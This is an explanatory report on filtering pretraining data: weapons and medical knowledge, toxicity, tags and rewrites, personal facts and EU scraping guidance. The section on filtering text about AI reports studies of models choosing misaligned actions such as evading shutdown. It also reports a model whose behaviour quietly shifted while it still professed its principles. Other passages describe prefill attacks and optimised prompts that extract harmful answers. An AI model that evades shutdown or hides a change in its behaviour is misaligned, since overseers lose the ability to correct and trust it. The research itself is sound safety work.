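A model that has never learned what ocrelizumab treats can't infer from the drug's name that Anna Keller has multiple sclerosis. Several teams have tested whether filtering can produce this ignorance. They removed a whole subject from the training text, trained models from scratch and measured what the models still knew. In this research, the forget domain is the subject the filter should remove, and the retain domain is made up of the subjects it should leave intact.

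Filtering out a subject can reduce a model's accuracy on it to nearly the level of guessing. It barely affects most other subjects, though the effect is larger on closely related ones. Small labelling errors can make a filter much less effective.

### Why the experiments use dangerous subjects

These studies filtered out knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or a harmless subject as a stand-in for it. None filtered out facts about people. One reason is that training models from scratch is expensive, and the fear of weapons gives developers and governments a motive to pay for it.

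Knowledge of a subject is also much easier to test than knowledge of people's private lives. WMDP, a public multiple-choice exam, already tests weapons-related knowledge, although it and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. To write an exam on the private lives of millions of people, someone would have to collect the facts that the filter should remove.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They chose biology as the related subject that the model should still know after filtering.

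These experiments are useful for personal data because only a training experiment can show how much a classifier's mistakes affect the finished model. Precision and recall measure only how accurate the classifier's labels are.

### Two filters for dangerous knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared six ways of detecting weapons-related text, from matching a list of names to giving a large language model written instructions. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some by answering questions from WMDP for the harmful examples and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. The large model with instructions had the highest F1, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. They used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples,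 which reached 0.94.

They then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. The unfiltered model, which Chen and colleagues describe only as medium-sized, knew little about the forget domain to begin with. If the 0.4-point error they report for each score is a standard error, the true reduction could range from about 22% to 44%.

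Chen and colleagues also combined the small classifier with the large one in a two-step filter, which should have been more accurate. But the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons-related questions than the model trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which the large classifier had scored well. Minamoto and colleagues' classifiers for sensitive Japanese text had the same problem, scoring very well on a standard test but poorly on new web pages.

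In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a clearer result with larger models and a cruder filter. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific text. A language model extracted a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the subject to be filtered out. The simplest filter deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A two-step version deleted only those that a classifier also flagged.

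The team anticipated the problem Chen and colleagues had encountered. They trained their classifier partly on about 60,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and a language model had labeled, so it learned from difficult cases in the corpus itself.

The table gives the accuracy of each model. Guessing gives 25% on both tests of the forget domain.

| Main stage | Final stage | Forget domain, multiple choice | Forget domain, answers rated separately | General tests |
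|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-step | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The two tests of the forget domain differ in how easily a model can guess. The multiple-choice test shows all four answers together, and their wording may contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the roughly 32% of original questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. In the other test, the model rates each answer without being shown the alternatives, and all four filtered models scored close to chance.

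Some filtered models have higher general scores mostly because of one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Without that test, all five averages are between 58% and 60%.

The filter had little effect on these scores even though it deleted a lot of harmless text. On the team's test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%, and its precision fell to 44% when the test included web pages. Precision was probably even lower on the full corpus. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two-step filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed alone. O'Brien and colleagues caution that deleting so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. For example, a test of common sense or reading comprehension would not show that a filter had removed one group's writing.

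### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford investigated whether a filter could do less damage by removing only the relevant parts of a document. This required a label for every token, which would be tedious for people to supply. They generated the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which become active for a recognisable topic. The procedure had four steps:

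- **Find the medical features.** One language model described each feature in words, and another judged whether the description was medical. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
- **Label the clearest tokens.** A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual, at four standard deviations above their average.
- **Extend the labels to neighbours.** A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one of the features was active at all. The program repeated this until no labels changed. In "insert the catheter", this step is meant to add the first two words to the third.
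- **Train a cheaper classifier.** Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team trained a model of 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens.

The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or to malicious software. It reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 on the same task for ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model. Rathi and Radford also trained a document classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.941 on a different task.

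The classifier's definition of medicine comes mostly from the exams used for testing. It includes symptoms, treatments and human physiology, but not mental illness, pregnancy or public health. A privacy filter would need to cover a person's depression or pregnancy, so even a perfect version of this classifier would have the wrong boundaries for that purpose.

Medical text was widely scattered. In FineWeb-Edu, the study's training data, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Another 37% were more than a tenth medical, which leaves 40% with a small amount. A document filter must keep or delete such a page whole. The study's filter flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical.

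Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches by training models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. Whenever both filters reduced the models' knowledge of medicine by the same amount, the token filter reduced their knowledge of biology less.

A developer can filter a token by loss masking or by removal. Training normally adjusts the model to reduce its loss on each token. Loss masking skips this adjustment for medical tokens, but the model still uses them as context for later predictions. Removal skips the adjustment and also replaces the tokens with a placeholder. In the sentence "The nurse gave him warfarin before lunch", a model under loss masking is not trained to predict "warfarin" but uses the word when predicting "before lunch", while a model under removal receives only the placeholder. Masking keeps sentences intact, but it may let the model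 learn something about the words it was supposed to miss.

### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

Here C_filtered is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering.

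These figures can be converted to model sizes because the team gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. The token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million would. For document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000, unlike the figure of 30, apparently depends on extending a trend below the range the team measured.

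The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Larger models predicted medical text better even when trained on filtered data, but models trained on unfiltered data improved faster.

Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on exams, since answering questions is a different task from predicting text. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and no filter noticeably affected other subjects. When the models wrote answers to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model wrote that Covid typically comes with temperatures below 0°C.

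A developer could therefore prevent the inference about Keller's diagnosis by removing medicine from the corpus. But the resulting model would be useless to Keller for questions about her treatment.

Filtering also has to start early. When the team left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble* that a model can forget personal details it saw only early in training. This is probably because a specific detail fades unless the model sees it again, while general knowledge of medicine lasts longer.

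### How labelling errors weaken a filter

Any real classifier will leave some medical tokens in the corpus and remove some harmless ones. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one at random with probability r. If the classifier's original accuracy is a, the new error rate is

error = (1 − a)(1 − r) + ar.

Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, or an error rate of 11%. Flipping one label in ten raised the error rate to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error rate. The first extra errors weakened the filter a great deal, and further errors made less and less difference.

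This is probably because the effect of additional leaked text depends on its size relative to what has already leaked. If the share of medical text that escapes the filter rises from 1% to 2%, the model trains on twice as much medical text, but a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 2%.

A lower threshold can compensate for a mediocre classifier. Suppose the same corpus has 90 billion other tokens. The table uses invented error rates to show what remains at two thresholds.

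| Threshold | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 2% | 1 billion | 88 billion |
| Low | 99% | 40% | 0.1 billion | 54 billion |

Lowering the threshold reduces the medical text tenfold but the other text by less than half. Enough text remains for a model to learn ordinary subjects, and a larger model with more computing power can make up for some of the loss. Rathi and Radford found that lower thresholds gave a better trade-off as models grew, but also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

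Their evidence that lowering the threshold would compensate for a poor classifier is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best one. The method also works only if the missed tokens score just below the threshold. If a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to its scores, as the random flips were, a lower threshold won't catch them efficiently.

Two other results are encouraging for categories that are hard to label. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it, the token classifiers made only slightly worse filters. Human annotators could therefore label whole pages, which is much quicker than labelling words. A strong token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels also outperformed the weaker one, whereas a strong document classifier did not.

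In Rathi and Radford's study, better classifiers also made better filters when each removed exactly 20% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues had not found this pattern. The choice of test data may explain the difference, since Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on documents from the corpus they intended to filter.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that depends less on labels. During training, labelled examples of the subject to be removed update only one part of the model, which the developer can later delete. Unlabelled examples of the same subject then mostly update that part as well. In a test on Wikipedia, this method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than either of two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method also outperformed filtering when some labels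 were wrong.

### A filter with nearly perfect labels

Protein models offer a test of filtering in which the data is much easier to label. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study published by the UK AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. They didn't need a classifier to judge each sequence, because a scientific catalogue records which organism it came from. This is equivalent to filtering web pages by provenance.

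The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The filters were nested. The narrowest removed only a small group of viral proteins, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms.

The effect of filtering was selective and grew with model size. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. With all viral proteins filtered out, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the two increases were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

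Removing more data gave diminishing returns. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% against 0.11%), but at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much (0.161 against 0.102).

The average also hides large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about three-quarters of the measured damage to predictions of missing amino acids. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families, performance on the others barely changed. A narrow filter can therefore preserve performance on related material, but it gives little protection against anything it doesn't cover.

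The team trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are somewhat uncertain. Their tests measure how well a model predicts protein properties, not how much harm someone could do with it.

### When a model trains against the removed text

A filter normally just discards the text it flags, but later training on the removed subject can restore what the filter kept out. To make that harder, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reuse some of the flagged text as negative examples. They used a classifier to rank FineWeb-Edu documents by medical content and removed the top-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on text from the top 5%, which made the model worse at predicting it.

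The tested models had 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how much each method increased the largest model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filter. A higher number means the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
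| Document filter with negative examples | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Either filter alone harmed the model's performance on biology about a third as much as on medicine. That is more damage to the neighbouring subject than Rathi and Radford's exam scores suggest, perhaps because loss can reflect changes too small to alter which answer a model picks.

Classifier errors have additional consequences under this method. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and the document is left out of the negative examples. Training against other medical texts can offset this only if the effect extends to the missed document. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, it is removed from the training data and the model may also train against it. If a toxicity filter mistook wedding announcements by gay couples for abuse, they would become rare in the corpus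 and the model would also learn to treat such text as unlikely.

Glarou and Jaggi reduce this risk by taking the negative examples from the text the classifier scores highest and using a lower threshold for deletion. But they did not vary the classifier's quality, so nobody has measured how much damage its errors do under this method.

### Would the results hold for private facts?

A subject such as medicine is easy to detect because it has a distinctive vocabulary, but a private fact may occupy one sentence on an otherwise ordinary page and use words that also appear in thousands of harmless articles. Minamoto and colleagues' classifiers often flagged such articles by mistake.

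Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy in this case. When a developer lowers the threshold of a medical filter, the extra text it deletes is mostly about other subjects, which the web has in abundance. But the texts just below the threshold of a filter meant to catch facts about people's health are largely general articles about health. Deleting those too would turn the privacy filter into a medical filter, and the model might end up knowing as little about medicine as the ones Rathi and Radford trained.

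A private fact is easier to filter out than a subject because it appears in fewer texts. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the texts it should. If a million documents discuss a subject, 50,000 will remain, and a model can learn a lot from those. If a private fact appears on only one page, there is a 95% chance that the filter will remove it. Even if the page gets through, the model probably won't be able to repeat the fact. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), attacks recovered 3 of 1,806 email addresses that had appeared once in the training data, compared with 1,191 of 4,422 that had appeared at least 50 times.

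O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A person's diagnosis fits that description even better than medicine does, if a classifier can find it. But while a model learns only slightly more about a subject as a whole when the filter misses 5% of documents, a privacy filter that misses 5% of people gives them no protection at all.

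A model may also learn a fact from pages that don't state it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measured how often models must see a fact to recall it. It notes that models rarely learn facts in isolation, because other text may give them enough information for an educated guess. If Keller's local newspaper thanked her for speaking at a meeting of multiple sclerosis patients, a model could guess her diagnosis from the article even after the filter had removed her blog.

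Token filtering seems well suited to private facts, since it could remove one sentence and leave the rest of the page. The result would depend on which words the developer filters and how. Suppose a developer applied loss masking only to the name in "Anna Keller has multiple sclerosis". The model would not be trained to predict "Anna Keller", but it would still be trained to predict "multiple sclerosis" after her name, which is the association the developer wants to prevent. The developer would have to replace the name with a placeholder or mask the diagnosis as well.

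It is also unclear whether filtering private facts would become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse even for filtering subjects, if very capable models can learn from the few examples the filter misses. Private facts seem more vulnerable to this, because a single missed page may contain the whole fact.

Researchers could test the effect of filtering directly by adding diagnoses of invented people to a corpus, as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies. They could train one model on the full corpus and another on a version cleaned by a real privacy filter, then ask both models about the invented people and the illnesses. The answers about the people would show how well the filter protected them, and the answers about the illnesses would show how much general knowledge the model lost.

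Even a successful filter would affect only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the filtered subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could likewise read Keller's blog and report her diagnosis, even if the developer had removed every page about her from the training data.

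## How does filtering change the way a model behaves?

A model's behaviour includes its tone, what it refuses to do and how it treats a subject. It also includes whether a chatbot that finds Anna Keller's diagnosis online passes it on to her employer. Developers shape behaviour mostly in post-training, when they train the pretrained model on example conversations and reward the responses they prefer. But post-training builds on what the model has already learned, so a pretraining filter can affect behaviour too.

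Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes a model behave better or worse. A model imitates its training data, so removing undesirable text should leave it with fewer bad examples to copy. But a model may need to have seen such text to recognise it and respond well, much as a person who has never heard a slur might repeat it without knowing it is offensive.

### When removing toxic text backfires

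Most of the evidence comes from studies of toxicity filters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents that the Perspective classifier scored as toxic. The mildest filter kept 98% of the text and the strictest kept 61%. The team then measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested whether it could identify toxic text written by people.

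Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but also worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on a corpus that excluded the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%. Having less training text may explain some of that drop, but it probably doesn't explain the loss in detection, because models got better at identifying toxicity when Longpre and colleagues used a quality filter that removed more than half of C4. Those models also produced more toxic text, so a developer can't rely on a quality filter to reduce it.

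Few people use a model straight after pretraining, however. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore tested what happens once a developer tries to make the model less toxic. They trained models of one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, to which they added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mixture and then tried several remedies:

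- **Prompting** adds an instruction to be respectful.
- **Steering** shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on good responses.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.

The table gives the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on two standard sets of prompts.

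| Remedy | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

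The model trained partly on 4chan was initially more toxic than the one trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after every detoxification method. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data came from 4chan. Above that proportion, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on C4.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

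E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction with a length of one. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction tends to overlap heavily with others, so steering a model away from toxicity would also disturb something harmless. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the team added more examples of it. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected toxicity only about one percentage point better, on average, after training with 25% 4chan.

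The results for strong steering look better than they are, because steering also damages the model's general ability to predict text. It raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but the C4 model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering, whose losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because the losses are almost equal and developers commonly use DPO.

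Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance.

### Refusing a subject the model never learned

Rathi and Radford found that filtering could make a model easier to control. They fine-tuned their largest models, some of them trained on text with medical content filtered out, to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. In tests with new questions, the model trained with a placeholder in place of each medical token refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary requests more often.

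The other two filters did not have this advantage. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model trained with a document filter refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Pretraining pipelines usually filter by deleting whole documents, so the experiment's encouraging result does not apply to the most common kind of filtering.

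Rathi and Radford think that the model learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers trained on a filtered model's internal activity separated medical from other text almost as well as in an unfiltered model. But these classifiers did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model could therefore learn to refuse all medical questions, but might struggle to answer a question about a safe dose while refusing one about a poisonous dose.

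### What might reconcile the results

Rathi and Radford explain that their results don't contradict the work on toxicity because the experiments removed different things. "Go back where you came from" is abusive in some settings, but every word in it is common in harmless text, so a toxicity filter can remove the abusive uses and still leave the model familiar with the words. Medicine, by contrast, has thousands of words that rarely occur elsewhere. A model that has never seen "ocrelizumab" can refuse because the word is unfamiliar, but it can't recognize abuse that way.

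The amount removed probably matters too. If a model refuses a subject because it is unfamiliar, the filter has to remove nearly all the material on that subject. That could explain why the other two filters did worse. A document filter leaves medical words on pages that are mostly about something else, and loss masking leaves every medical word in the model's input. By contrast, a model seems to need a moderate number of examples to recognise a style. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the amount of both kinds of text in one experiment.

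Model size cannot account for the disagreement, because all the models had between 1 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, which limits what we can infer about them from these results. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' small disadvantage in recognising medical text shrank as the models grew. A large model might similarly learn to recognise abuse from news reports and the few examples that a filter misses.

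### Tagging and rewriting instead of deleting

A developer can train a model on the text a classifier flags instead of deleting it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compares filtering with several alternatives, including conditional training. In this method, a classifier scores each sentence or line, and a program puts a "good" marker in front of those that pass a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model learns from both kinds of text and learns which marker goes with each. The developer then starts the model's output with the "good" marker to get good text. When the classifier scores text for toxicity or personal identifiers, the developer also prevents the model from writing either marker itself, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

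In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used tags and several kinds of rewriting. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of original and altered text. After post-training, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which is harmless in itself but tends to weaken a model's safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

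| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of requests based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus essays explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful text | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe than training on everything, but each kind of altered text made it safer. One kind had warning tags at random positions in harmful passages. The tags helped partly because the team also changed how the model generates text. At each step, a program compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to a tag. When the team added tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, so the model seems to need to see them in pretraining.

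Rewriting can lose information. In one example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The opening of the conversation mentions neither the city nor the year.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues followed up with *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained one model on safe text alone and added the altered text for others from the start, or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining, and those that saw the altered text from 20% or 60% onwards were the safest. When the program used the tags to choose continuations, including the altered text from the start worked best.

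Training only on safe text also left out the refusals and explanations, which may have hurt the model more than leaving out the harmful material. The result therefore doesn't prove that a model needs to be trained on harmful text.

A third option is to add commentary. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a classifier's verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after roughly every 100 words of training text. After unsafe passages, they also inserted a signal to stop writing. The model learned to write these verdicts about its own output and to stop after an "unsafe" verdict. In tests with models of 1.7 billion parameters, attacks were less successful against this model than against a conventionally trained model or Maini and colleagues' model.

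The same team used invented texts about fictional drugs and their effects to study why deletion may not be enough. In this setup, a user may ask what a drug does, but not which drug would cause a particular harm. The team deleted every sentence that went from a harm to a drug and trained a small model on the rest. An attacker who supplied the opening of the answer could still get the forbidden information 31% of the time, because the model had learned which drugs cause which harms and could reverse the connection. Deleting all mention of harmful effects nearly stopped the attacks, but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. When the team added the verdicts to the filtered text, attacks succeeded 8% of the time and accuracy was 75%.

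Tags and commentary leave personal data in the training set, which is a serious drawback. If a developer tags the stolen clinic file that contains Keller's diagnosis, the model may become less likely to repeat the diagnosis, but the developer has still used the file and the model may still have memorised it. Rewriting the file avoids this only if the new version leaves out the details that identify her. These methods are better suited to text that is harmful to imitate than to text that nobody should have used.

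### Filtering text about AI

Some developers may also want to filter text about AI. A model trained on many stories about deceptive machines might learn that people expect AI assistants to be deceptive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. For two others, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

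They then gave each model several thousand scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, such as accepting or evading a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against their developers' or users' intentions.

| Training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
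| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the fairer test, because the team wrote the synthetic documents around the scenarios in the other column. Filtering helped in both columns, but adding good examples helped far more. Tice and colleagues note that in many of the good examples, an AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. The filtered model had little to learn from because it had seen almost no examples of an AI system facing such a choice.

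The differences shrank after post-training but did not disappear. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the original text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on the original text. Similarly, training on toxic text from 4chan made a model easier to correct later.

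A test on a more capable model was less encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with the same synthetic documents and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team added the documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but the effects were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model that had seen neither. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly.

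OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment of either kind may make the issue more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. The experiment only added documents, so it doesn't test whether removing text about AI helps.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can undo such effects. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about fictional shipping dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. Then they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter.

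In conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change. If the effects of filtering are equally fragile, a developer would need to test how the model behaves after all its training, in addition to asking about its principles.

### Discretion with private information

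No published experiment appears to have tested how filtering personal or restricted text out of pretraining data affects a model's discretion, such as whether it gives a patient's diagnosis to her doctor but withholds it from her employer. Work on conditional training has included personal identifiers, but it aimed to make a model write fewer of them in general.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment that added irrelevant details about users, such as demographic and financial information, to a set of empathetic conversations. None of the conversations misused these details, yet models fine-tuned on them became worse at keeping private information in its proper context. The paper attributes this to the models learning to treat any available information as free to use. If pretraining has a similar effect, removing incidental personal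 details from web pages might make a model more discreet.

The toxicity experiments suggest the opposite. A breach of confidence, like an insult, can consist entirely of familiar words and be wrong only because of the setting. A model may need to read about people keeping secrets and people betraying them before it can tell the two apart. A crude privacy filter would remove many such accounts, including an advice column where a named reader asks whether to tell her manager about an illness.

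Familiarity with such text is evidently not enough, though. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models for three of the parameters in Nissenbaum's theory: the type of information, the recipient and the terms on which it is shared. The models represented each parameter as a separate direction, but they still disclosed things they should have withheld. Steering the models along these directions separately reduced violations more than steering them along a single privacy direction.

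To test how a privacy filter affects a model's discretion, researchers could train one model with the filter and one without, then give both the same post-training. They would then put the same private facts in both models' prompts and set tasks that require sharing some of them and withholding others. Since both models would have been given the facts, a difference in what they disclosed would reflect their behaviour rather than their knowledge.

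## What do regulators ask of these filters, and can outsiders check them?

Most of the evidence on filtering comes from researchers who published what they removed. A company that sells a chatbot may describe its filters in a sentence or two, and nobody can tell from the finished model which pages the filters deleted or missed. European regulators have started to spell out which filters developers should run, but so far they haven't asked developers to publish how often those filters are wrong.

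### Before, during and after collection

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain how the board thinks the GDPR applies to private companies that collect web text for training. The board took comments until 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its consultation page still had only the first version.

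The guidelines also cover companies that train on a crawl someone else made. The crawler's operator and the developer are each responsible for their own use of the data, so a developer who starts from Common Crawl can't leave the filtering to Common Crawl.

The table lists the main measures, with the weaknesses that tests of similar filters have revealed.

| Stage | What the EDPB asks for | Known weakness |
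|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Exclude sites that by their nature hold sensitive data, such as those used mainly by minors, and sites that clearly oppose scraping | Copies on other sites get through |
| During and after collection | Use patterns to remove identifiers with a fixed format, such as phone numbers | Many false matches, and a diagnosis has no format |
| After collection | Delete special category data immediately or as soon as the developer identifies them | Somebody has to identify them first |
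| During development | Make the model resist attempts to extract personal data | Models can learn facts from paraphrases |
| After release | Filter and monitor what the system writes | The data stay in the model |

The pattern-based filters are the easiest to build, but they can be unreliable. The board suggests patterns for social security numbers, for example, but Subramani and colleagues found that almost all of the matches for such patterns in the C4 corpus were false.

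Special category data, such as facts about health or religion, are harder to filter. The board wants developers to apply filters that prevent their collection, but it doesn't name a technique. Before a crawler downloads a page, it usually has little more than the address, so a filter at that point can only exclude sites or sections of sites. After the download, the developer needs something like the Japanese classifiers that Minamoto and colleagues trained. When the better of these was run on new web pages, fewer than half of its flags were correct.

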